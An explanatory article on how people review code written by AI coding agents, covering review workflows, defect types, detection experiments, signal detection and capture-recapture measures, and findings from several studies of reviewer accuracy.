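# How accurately people review AI-generated code, and how reviewer behaviour is measured

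## What it means to review AI-generated code

In code review, a person examines a change to a program's source code before it becomes part of the program. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) dates the first rigorous form of code review to 1976, when Michael Fagan published his inspection method. It used a trained moderator, a face-to-face meeting of a small team, written checklists and a record of the defects. Most teams now use a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read the change on screen when they have time, comment on it and approve it. It is harder to judge the quality of a review from these comments and approvals than from the defect counts that inspections produced.

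A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with limited human direction. The person who reviews its work is often the last check before the code reaches users. Researchers need experiments to measure how many faults these reviewers catch. They can study how reviewers behave in ordinary work from logs and records, which are plentiful but easy to misread.

### One change, from request to merge

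Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add a feature that lets customers download their old invoices. The agent reads the relevant files, writes a function that takes an invoice number and returns the document, and adds a button to the account page. The developer gets a first chance to check the work when it appears as a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds and removes. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, removed lines appear in red and added lines in green, and each edit has its own Keep and Undo controls, according to Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*. The developer can therefore keep some edits and undo others.

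Clicking Keep does not always save an edit or show that someone has read it. According to that guide, the editor saves nothing until the user accepts it. But Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* describes pending edits that are already on disk, so the program and its tests run on the changed files whether or not anyone has looked at them. Keep then only clears the "pending" mark. In Visual Studio, a separate Microsoft product, a developer can also keep every outstanding edit at once, according to Microsoft's *Copilot agent mode*. A logged Keep may therefore reflect either a careful reading or a single click that accepted the whole batch.

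To produce the invoices as PDF files, the agent needs a software library that the shop does not yet use, and installing it means running a command on the developer's machine. The editor may show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action before it runs. The developer then has to decide whether the command is safe to run, a much narrower question than whether the invoice function is correct. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* notes that rules and saved approvals can also permit an action, so not every command leads to a prompt. Prompts can appear at any stage of the agent's work, including before there is a diff to read.

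Once satisfied with the changes, the developer opens a pull request, which submits them for review on a hosting service such as GitHub. The service typically runs automated tests, which are small programs that execute the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Then a colleague opens the diff. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, she can comment without taking a position, request changes, or approve the changes as ready to merge into the main code. If she requests changes, the developer or the agent revises the code and she looks again. Repository administrators can require approval before merging, but not all projects do.

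People also steer agents in ways these checking points don't capture. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly at work. The developers wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions before the agent started, and drafted plans with it. They rarely watched it while it worked. They talked most about reviewing the finished output.

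### Kinds of defect

The invoice function can have several kinds of problem. A functional bug makes the program do something other than what its users need, such as showing the wrong total on invoices from before a tax change. A security flaw lets someone misuse the program. If the function never checks whose invoice it is fetching, a customer can change the number in the web address and read another customer's invoice. A maintainability problem doesn't affect what the program does but makes the code harder to understand or change, as when the agent writes a second copy of date-formatting code that the shop already has, or gives the function a misleading name.

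The missing ownership check is also a silent defect, a fault that produces no error message or visible failure. Every test in which a customer downloads her own invoice passes. A test can only catch what somebody thought to test for, and if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Even so, participants interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One said that test results are easier to review than code, and several added that relying on tests works only as well as the tests do.

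### What review is for

Developers most often say they review code to find defects, but defects account for a modest share of review comments. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied teams at Microsoft in 2012. Of the 873 programmers and testers who answered their survey, 44% ranked finding defects as their main motivation. The researchers also sorted 570 comments from real reviews by subject. Of these, 78 (14%) concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, and five concerned security. Another 29% suggested improvements other than corrections, such as making the code more readable or removing unused parts.

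Interviewees said they also reviewed code to spread knowledge of it beyond the person who wrote it, find better solutions, and keep the team aware of what its members were doing. One developer added his whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everybody would hear about his change. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a more recent survey of people who write research software, found that 62.3% strongly agreed and 29.5% somewhat agreed that review makes code more maintainable.

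Review comments show what reviewers raised, but not what anyone fixed. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, therefore compared the code that authors submitted with the code that reviewers finally accepted. They classified more than 1,400 changes by hand, from a toolkit for monitoring software quality (ConQAT) and a program for simulating molecules (GROMACS). About a quarter of the changes were functional (19% to 31% across three samples). The rest improved maintainability, and edits to comments in the code were the largest single category. The researchers counted changes that fitted both headings as functional, so a quarter is, if anything, an overestimate. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, attribute a lower figure of 15% to this study, but that does not match the study's counts. It is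 close to Bacchelli and Bird's 14%, which is a share of comments, not of changes.

Neither percentage is a detection rate. Each describes the make-up of what reviews produced, and says nothing about how many faults the reviewers overlooked.

In two of the three samples that Beller and colleagues examined, ConQAT and GROMACS, more than half of the tasks went through review without a single change. Developers attributed this in the ConQAT sample to a practised team of two who produced many of the tasks. For GROMACS, the researchers attributed the small number of changes to less strict and less detailed reviewing. A review that reports no bugs is therefore ordinary, and doesn't by itself show whether the code was good or the reviewer missed something.

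### Outcome, behaviour and self-report

If the colleague at the online shop approves the invoice change while it still lacks the ownership check, researchers can ask whether she caught the fault (outcome), what she did while reviewing (behaviour), and what she says she did (self-report). They use different instruments to gather evidence for each.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of oversight in a laboratory study of programmers working with a coding agent. Effective oversight was the outcome, scored as yes or no depending on whether the participant identified and fixed a defect the researchers had planted. Behavioural oversight covered visible actions such as inspecting the code, going back to the requirements, running the program on one's own inputs and questioning the agent. For perceived oversight, participants rated from 1 to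 5 how confident they were in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it.

Outcomes are the hardest of these to observe, because somebody has to know the right answer in advance. In ordinary work nobody has a complete list of the faults in a change, only those that someone eventually noticed. Researchers therefore place known faults, called seeded defects, in the code. Even then, they have to define "caught", because a reviewer may flag a fault that nobody repairs. *Looks Fine to Me* counted a fault as caught only if it was repaired, while other studies count flagged faults. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) adds that a useful comment can lead to an incomplete repair, or to one that a later revision undoes.

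Behaviour leaves far more traces, but they are hard to interpret. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom pointed out that even a long exchange with an agent can be mindless if it consists of "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Conversely, a reviewer who doesn't touch the mouse or keyboard for three minutes may be reading closely. A study can also measure behaviour in fine detail but deliberately not measure how well people review. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code with planted faults, but told them that nobody would assess their performance and did not score how many faults they found. The recordings can therefore show where people looked and for how long, but not whether those who looked longer found more faults.

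People's accounts of their own reviewing are easy to collect, but they can be wrong even when they are honest. Several of the 12 interviewees noticed a lapse in their checking only after something visibly failed. Claims about whole projects can be wrong too. Beller and colleagues started with more than 30 established open-source projects that claimed to review code routinely, but the records showed that only two reviewed every change. Self-reports are still the only direct source on some matters, such as why a developer chose not to look at the code.

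### What changes when an agent wrote the code

The most obvious difference from reviewing a colleague's code is quantity, since agents produce code faster than people can read it. Reviewers may also need to reread more. A reviewer who asks a colleague to correct one line can usually expect only that line to change, but developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent asked for a small fix may also alter other parts of the code, so they felt obliged to reread all of it after each attempt.

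Flawed code from an agent also tends to look finished. An agent's code usually has consistent formatting and sensible names, and it comes with a fluent summary of what it does. Reviewers rely on surface signs even when the author is human. A senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird about reviews in which somebody commented on the formatting and missed a security problem. Clumsiness in a colleague's code could prompt a reviewer to slow down, but an agent's code is probably clumsy less often. The invoice function, for example, is missing an ownership check, but all its lines look competent.

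The loss of a human author may matter more than either of these. At Microsoft in 2012, reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the reason for a change, and in 20% to 40% of cases they asked the author in person. The developer responsible for the invoice function can say what she requested, but she may not know why the code takes the form it does. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees said of code an agent had written that "my understanding of it is very surface level", and had spent a good while working out how to change a font size. The agent will explain its code on request, but another interviewee estimated that such explanations were wrong about a tenth of the time, and delivered just as confidently as the rest. Khojah and colleagues note that reviewers also sometimes approve a colleague's change because they trust the colleague to deal with any remaining problems. When the author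 is an agent, it is unclear who is expected to do so.

Much of this rests on what 17 developers said in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Self-reports can be inaccurate, and not all of these suggest laxer review. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another said that agent-written code in an established system needed stricter review than human-written code. A third, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was content to let the agent "just run wild".

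## How a reviewer's accuracy is calculated

Researchers need code with known faults to find out whether a strict reviewer catches more faults than a relaxed one. They ask people to review the code, then count the faults each person catches. The score depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test and what they count.

### Setting up a detection experiment

Researchers begin by choosing the faults to plant. For *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues wrote a 160-line Java change that lets people register for a web service, and put two security flaws in it. After a database error, the program copies the user's email address and password details into a log file. It also scrambles stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. They wrote the change from scratch so that no participant would already know the code.

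Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 small programs, guided by a published classification of the problems that reviewers find. In a program that converts numbers between formats, for example, they made the hexadecimal conversion use base 8 instead of base 16. They left out bugs that would crash a program, which they thought unrealistic in code submitted for review.

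The researchers also have to establish which faults the code really contains. Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers to review the change without telling them about its two flaws, and each engineer found both. Thirteen trial runs then helped the researchers remove other problems that might distract reviewers.

A list of planted issues can still be incomplete. In the Tufano study, two of the researchers and an outside developer checked the programs before issues were planted in them. Each program held about four planted issues, and reviewers typically found half of them. But developers who reviewed without AI help reported 7.7 issues per review on average, so most of what they reported was not on the list. Scoring all of these extra issues as false alarms would be wrong. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two other developers rated the extra issues 1.8 on average, not far below the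 2.2 they gave the planted ones.

Researchers must then decide what to tell the reviewers. Braz and colleagues asked all reviewers to take the task seriously and to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. They hid their interest in security from one group, which found far fewer of the flaws than the reviewers who were told about it.

Finally, the researchers have to decide what counts as catching a fault. Suppose 100 people review the online shop's invoice function, which lets any customer read other customers' invoices. Sixty reject the change, many of them only because it duplicates existing code. Thirty-five comment on the line that fetches the invoice, though some just ask for a faster query. Twenty point out that the code never checks who owns the invoice. The detection rate is 60% if rejecting the change counts as a catch, 35% if the reviewer must comment on the right line,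 and 20% if the reviewer must name the right cause. Dissanayake and colleagues used a still stricter definition, counting only faults that were repaired.

Apart from repairing the flaw, naming its cause is the most meaningful of these definitions, but someone has to judge whether a vague comment qualifies. In the Tufano study, two researchers independently read all 72 reviews and disagreed about the counts in only three. As a further check, Braz and colleagues revealed the flaws to participants after each review, asked whether they had found them, and compared the answers with the researchers' own reading of the comments.

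### From a tally to rates

Once the researchers have settled these matters, every reviewed change falls into one of four groups.

| | Reviewer flags the change | Reviewer approves the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty change** | Hit | Miss |
| **Sound change** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The simplest measures are fractions of these counts:

- Detection rate = hits ÷ all faulty changes
- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all sound changes
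- Precision = hits ÷ all flagged changes
- Faulty share of approvals = misses ÷ all approved changes

Precision matters most to the people who have to answer the objections, because when it is low, most objections waste their time. The share of approvals given to faulty code matters to the people who use the approved code.

An experiment needs correct changes as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. Many experiments include only faulty changes. Every participant in the Braz study reviewed the same faulty change, so the study gives detection rates but no false alarm rate.

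### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose two teams review the same 1,000 changes, 100 of which are faulty. Team A flags 40% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. Team B flags 60% and 40%, respectively.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged, of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Sound changes flagged, of 900 | 90 | 360 |
| Precision | 31% | 14% |
| Faulty share of approvals | 60 of 870 (6.9%) | 40 of 580 (6.9%) |
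| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.77 | 0.00 |

Team B catches more faults, but it also objects to four times as many sound changes, so its higher detection rate may come from objecting more readily. The overall percentage of correct decisions doesn't help much, because a team that approved everything unread would score 90%, higher than A's 85% or B's 60%.

Signal detection theory gives a reviewer two separate measures, one for how well they tell faulty code from sound code and one for how readily they object. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection among the theory's later uses. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies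 it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

The theory assumes that each change arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty changes arouse more on average, but the levels overlap because some faulty code looks fine and some sound code looks odd. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. To catch more faults with fewer false alarms, the reviewer must get better at telling faulty code from sound code, which reduces the overlap.

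Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty changes and the average for sound ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For team A, z(40%) is −0.253 and z(10%) is −1.282, so d′ is 1.03. For team B, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(40%) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.51. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faulty code from sound code.

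The same two numbers give the position of the threshold:

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive c means a reviewer tends to approve, and a negative c means a reviewer tends to object. Team A's c is 0.77. Team B's is zero, which is midway between the two averages.

Stanislaw and Todorov convert d′ from units of standard deviation into a percentage that is easier to picture. If a reviewer sees one faulty and one sound change side by side and has to pick the faulty one, the expected share of correct choices is the proportion of the bell curve below d′ ÷ √2. That is about 77% for team A and 64% for team B, where guessing would give 50%. If team A lowered its threshold to match B's detection rate and its sensitivity stayed the same, it would flag about 22% of the sound changes (197), compared with B's 360.

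Even so, a company might prefer team B, because it lets 40 faulty changes through while team A lets 60 through. A user who receives one approved change runs the same risk with either team, since both cut the faulty share from 10% before review to 6.9% among approved changes. The shares match because each team approves faulty changes at two-thirds the rate it approves sound ones (60% against 90% for A, and 40% against 60% for B). But B sends back 420 changes, against A's 130. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a needless objection, which d′ does not measure.

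Measuring sensitivity and criterion separately also helps managers choose the right remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion, and remedies aimed at that cause would fail if they had lost sensitivity instead. A drop in a code reviewer's detection rate could also have either cause, and managers can't tell which without measuring false alarms too.

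d′ is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both groups and has the same spread in each. That may not hold for code. Faults range from glaring to nearly invisible, so faulty changes could easily have the wider spread. A simple choice between flagging and approving gives researchers no way to test the assumption. They can test it by asking reviewers to rate their suspicion, say from 1 to 6, and calculating the detection and false alarm rates at every possible cut-off.

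The formula also fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Such rates are common when each person reviews only a few changes. A common remedy replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 ÷ n, where n is the number of changes the rate is based on, and a rate of 100% with (n − 0.5) ÷ n. Suppose a reviewer flags seven of ten faulty changes and none of ten sound ones. The corrected false alarm rate is 5%, which gives a d′ of about 2.2. If the reviewer had instead flagged none of 50 sound changes, d′ would be about 2.9. Differences in d′ can therefore come partly from how many sound changes the researchers included.

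### How the test conditions move the result

Prevalence is the share of changes that are faulty. If team A keeps its detection rate of 40% and its false alarm rate of 10% but only 1% of the changes are faulty, its precision falls from 31% to 4%, and 0.7% of its approvals are faulty. If 30% of the changes are faulty, its precision rises to 63%, and 22% of its approvals are faulty. The reviewers' ability is the same in both cases. Applying the precision from an experiment with many planted faults to ordinary work, where faults may be much rarer, is therefore misleading.

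Prevalence can also change how people behave. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common faults are, how sensitive the reviewer is, and what each outcome costs or gains. In its simplest form, the reviewer should object when the evidence favours "faulty" over "sound" by more than this ratio:

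(sound share ÷ faulty share) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

When 10% of changes are faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the ratio is 9. A reviewer with team A's sensitivity would then do best by flagging about 5% of the faulty changes and 0.4% of the sound ones. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio falls to 1, and the same reviewer would do best by flagging about 70% of the faulty changes and 30% of the sound ones. A reviewer who approves almost everything may therefore be careless, or may believe, perhaps wrongly, that faults are rare or that someone else will deal with the consequences.

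This is one reason it matters whether reviewers know they are being tested. Reviewers who suspect that researchers have planted faults will expect more of them than usual and lower their threshold. They may also read more carefully. Both changes would make reviewers look better in an experiment than in ordinary practice, but only careful reading would raise their sensitivity, d′. Volunteers who complete a study may also be unusually willing to concentrate. Of the 522 people who opened the Braz experiment, 357 left before the end. However, participants usually review unfamiliar code that they will never have to maintain, which could lower their scores.

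The difficulty of the faults can matter as much as any of this. Among the 33 participants who received no security instructions in that experiment, all of whom read the same 160 lines, seven spotted the weak password method but only one spotted the leak into the log file. A detection rate therefore depends on both the reviewers and the faults, and so does d′. If reviewers catch 90% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones, their detection rate is 55% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 34% on a test with four subtle faults for every obvious one.

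### Natural defects

Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than real mistakes. Researchers can instead use natural defects, which developers introduced by accident and somebody later found. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected such bugs to test AI review agents, and researchers could use the same method to test people. Human reviewers had pointed out some of the bugs before a pull request was merged, and others were found only afterwards.

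For the later bugs, the researchers had to identify which pull request had introduced each bug. The usual technique is to find the most recent earlier change to the lines that the fix altered. This can wrongly identify a harmless code cleanup as the source of the bug. After checking for such mistakes and for unclear bug reports, the researchers kept 689 of 1,168 candidate pairs.

The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but 64.2% of those found later. A test based only on past review comments would therefore be weighted towards bugs that are easier to catch. It would also give no credit for finding a bug the reviewers had missed, because the finding would match none of their comments.

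Bugs found after release are also an incomplete record of a program's faults. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that a bug report shows only that somebody filed it, not how many users met the fault, and that the software changes over time. A silent defect such as the invoice function's missing ownership check could go unreported for years. It is therefore hard to calculate a false alarm rate from natural defects, because a change without bug reports may still be faulty and a reviewer who objected to it may have been right. Yang and colleagues measured only how many known bugs the agents identified in their five highest-ranked comments.

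Differences in the age of code can also bias comparisons. People have had less time to find faults in code merged last month than in code merged three years ago. If agents wrote most of the recent code and people wrote most of the older code, a count of reported bugs will tend to make the agents' code look better than it is.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

When nobody knows how many faults the code contains, two reviewers working separately can provide a rough estimate. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biologists, who use it to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

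In code review, a fault that both reviewers find counts as a recaptured animal. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's faults. If that reviewer also found half of all the faults, the total must be 20:

estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different faults, so about four remain. The formula fails when the reviewers find no faults in common, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's version adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives (13 × 11) ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.4. This version always gives a number, but the result isn't always sensible. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case where one reviewer found 12 faults and the other found none, and gets a total of 12. That would mean no faults remain, even though the second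 reviewer found none of the 12.

The calculation assumes that reviewers find faults independently, so a fault found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This assumption often fails because some faults are easier to see than others. Suppose a program has ten easy faults, each of which either reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones with a 10% chance. Each reviewer will find about 12 faults, and they will share about 8.4 of them, nearly all easy. The formula then estimates a total of 17 faults, although there are 40. The reviewers would conclude that they had found almost all the faults when they had missed more than half.

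Reviewers who discuss the code before finishing tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate of the total number of faults too low. Giving reviewers the same AI review could have a similar effect. In the Tufano study, developers who began with ChatGPT's comments concentrated on the parts of the code those comments covered. Their 24 reviews covered 371 different lines, while 24 reviews written without help covered 484. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer specialises in security and the other in performance, because they will share few findings even when the code has few faults.

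Studies of the method differ on whether two reviewers are enough. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated code inspections under 48 combinations of reviewer skill and defect difficulty. Of the formulas tested, Chapman's was best for deciding whether a document needed another inspection, and using it was better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from real inspections of requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. With fewer than four inspectors, the estimates were inaccurate and generally too low. Both findings can be true, because a poor estimate of the total can still lead to the right decision about another inspection. But two reviewers are common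 in ordinary code review, and the real data give little reason to trust their estimate of how many defects remain.

### Small samples

Any of these estimates should come with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) argue for this with capture-recapture estimates in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*. In the example with 12 and 10 faults, the usual approximation for Chapman's formula gives a 95% interval that runs from below the 16 faults already found to about 25, so the data fit anything from no remaining faults to about nine.

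For a detection rate, the simplest interval behaves badly when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If one reviewer in 33 catches a flaw, it runs from −3% to 9%. Wilson's interval avoids such impossible values. For a detection rate p among n attempts, its two ends are

[p + k²/(2n) ± k × √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + k²/n)

where k is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Yang and colleagues used it when they checked 40 of their collected bugs by hand and judged 37 to be valid: the 92.5% has an interval of 80.1% to 97.4%. For one catch in 33 it gives 0.5% to 15%.

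If teams A and B had each reviewed only ten faulty changes and caught four and six, the confidence intervals for their catch rates would be 17–69% and 31–83%. These overlap too much to show which team catches more. With 100 faulty changes each and the same catch rates, the intervals narrow to 31–50% and 50–69%.

Adding reviewers does not make up for testing only a few flaws. Braz and colleagues had 150 participants but only two flaws, so their intervals account for uncertainty from the sampling of participants but not from the choice of flaws. With thousands more participants, the study could estimate precisely how often developers notice MD5, but it still would not show how often they notice a missing ownership check.

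## How many functional bugs reviewers find

How often people catch a functional bug depends heavily on the bug. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues planted six silent defects in agent-written code. The share of participants who repaired each defect ranged from 8% to 75%.

### Working with an agent that is sometimes wrong

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each completed six short tasks for software a gym might use, such as building class rosters and adding up members' bills. For each task, they read a brief and asked a coding agent to write the function it described. The agent put its code directly into their file. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it past automated checks whose contents they couldn't see.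 The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a visible failure for the third. A visible failure was an obvious fault, such as a function that returned nothing, which made the checks fail and was explained in a comment. After the first round, participants learned the results for their three solutions.

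Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome (39%). They readily spotted the visible failures, but this is weak evidence of careful review because they couldn't move on until the checks passed. The researchers scored catches only on faulty code, so neither a false alarm rate nor d′ can be calculated.

| Task | Silent defect | Repaired | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
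| Class times | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Class rosters | Drops a member from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
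| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Each rate is uncertain because there were only about 12 attempts per bug, but chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The Wilson interval is 1% to 35% for the class-time bug and 47% to 91% for the billing bug. The billing bug may be easier to find because most people know what a refund should do to a bill. The class-time bug is a "less than or equal to" that should be "less than", and it matters only when one class ends at the exact minute another begins. A different choice of six bugs could have made the 39% much higher or lower.

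Participants repaired 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, after they had seen their first results. Practice and suspicion may both explain some of the improvement. One participant had felt good about all three solutions, but after learning that one had failed, began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Developers rarely get this kind of feedback at work, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to how people review when nothing has made them suspicious.

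Programmers who rated themselves as more skilled also repaired more silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Where the checking broke down

The researchers used messages to the agent, test inputs and logs to reconstruct what each participant did on the silent-defect tasks. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. Most of the 43 failures happened because participants checked the wrong things.

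| How the participant failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to repair it | 4 |

Generic checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In the billing task, these checks would not necessarily reveal that the program ignored refunds. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it. To find this bug, participants had to read the code closely, or enter a charge with an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero.

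If recognising a defect had counted as a catch, participants would have caught 32 of 71 (45%).

In interviews afterwards, one participant said they had assumed the solution was correct once the tests and the checks had passed. Another had mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, which are unusual inputs that a program can easily get wrong. A third noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried it, and found the fault. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more on a serious one, so the experiment may understate some participants' ability to find bugs.

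Participants recognised the defect in 31% of cases in the first round and 54% in the second. They went beyond the required checks in 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, so counting checks would have hidden the improvement.

### Confidence, time and gaze

Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight often didn't match in this experiment. Participants who failed to repair a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. Sixteen participants repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. Participants who generally rated their thoroughness highly didn't generally check more than others.

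Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must be a result of finding the bug, because participants who found it then had to fix it and test the repair. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% versus 43%), but typing speed and mouse movement didn't distinguish success from failure. Participants may have been reading and thinking during the pauses, but waiting or daydreaming would look the same in a keyboard log.

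Gaze didn't reliably indicate whether participants repaired the defect. Smart glasses recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Across the group, participants made fewer fixations per minute on tasks where they repaired the defect (147) than on tasks where they didn't (167). But the 16 people with one success and one failure showed the opposite pattern, making about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded. The group difference may therefore have come from comparing different people. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't reliably distinguish success from failure either.

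A visible failure may briefly make people more alert. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people and the tasks differed, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Judging sound and faulty items together

Another experiment included both correct and faulty items, so it also gives a false alarm rate. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge ten AI-written assertions each. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error when some condition is false. Each assertion described what a function's result should look like, and participants decided whether it was right, assuming the function itself was correct.

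One such function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. An AI model wrote an assertion for it that skipped every pair of equal numbers, when it should only have skipped comparing an item with itself. If the list contains 2 twice, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion wrongly raises an error.

The participating programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They did better than guessing, because someone who guessed would have rejected correct and incorrect assertions equally often, and they rejected only 26% of the correct ones. Treating the averages as a detection rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26% gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, which indicates a limited ability to tell the two apart and a leaning towards approval. Their confidence averaged about 4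 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. The comments did not help overall. Poor comments lowered the odds of a correct judgement by about 40% compared with accurate ones, and participants who saw poor comments were more confident (4.25) than those who saw none (3.99). In a follow-up, ten programmers talked through their reasoning. They often compared an assertion with the function's description part by part, which may be why they missed code that resembled the description but behaved differently.

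Reviewers judging a single line don't have to search for the suspicious line, as they would when reviewing a change to a program. This should make the task easier, but each of these lines also contained a lot of logic.

### Starting from an AI review

Many reviewers now read an AI system's comments before forming their own view. In 2024, Tufano and colleagues tested the effect of this with 29 professional developers and ChatGPT running GPT-4. The developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines that contained planted issues, under three conditions. In the first they had no help, and in the second they started from a review by ChatGPT. In the third they started from a review that the researchers had written to identify every planted issue. The researchers had ChatGPT reword this review and told the developers that it was automated. The analysis compared 24 reviews from each condition.

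| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, 1–5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so developers who started from them added few more. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's suggestions on average and, as the previous section described, focused on the lines it had commented on. Their reports were longer mainly because they included more minor issues. Outside developers rated the severity of ChatGPT's other findings at 1.6 out of 3 on average, well below that of the planted issues.

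The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero, but the 95% interval runs from half the odds to twice the odds. The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant either. The experiment is good evidence against a very large benefit from that version of ChatGPT, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

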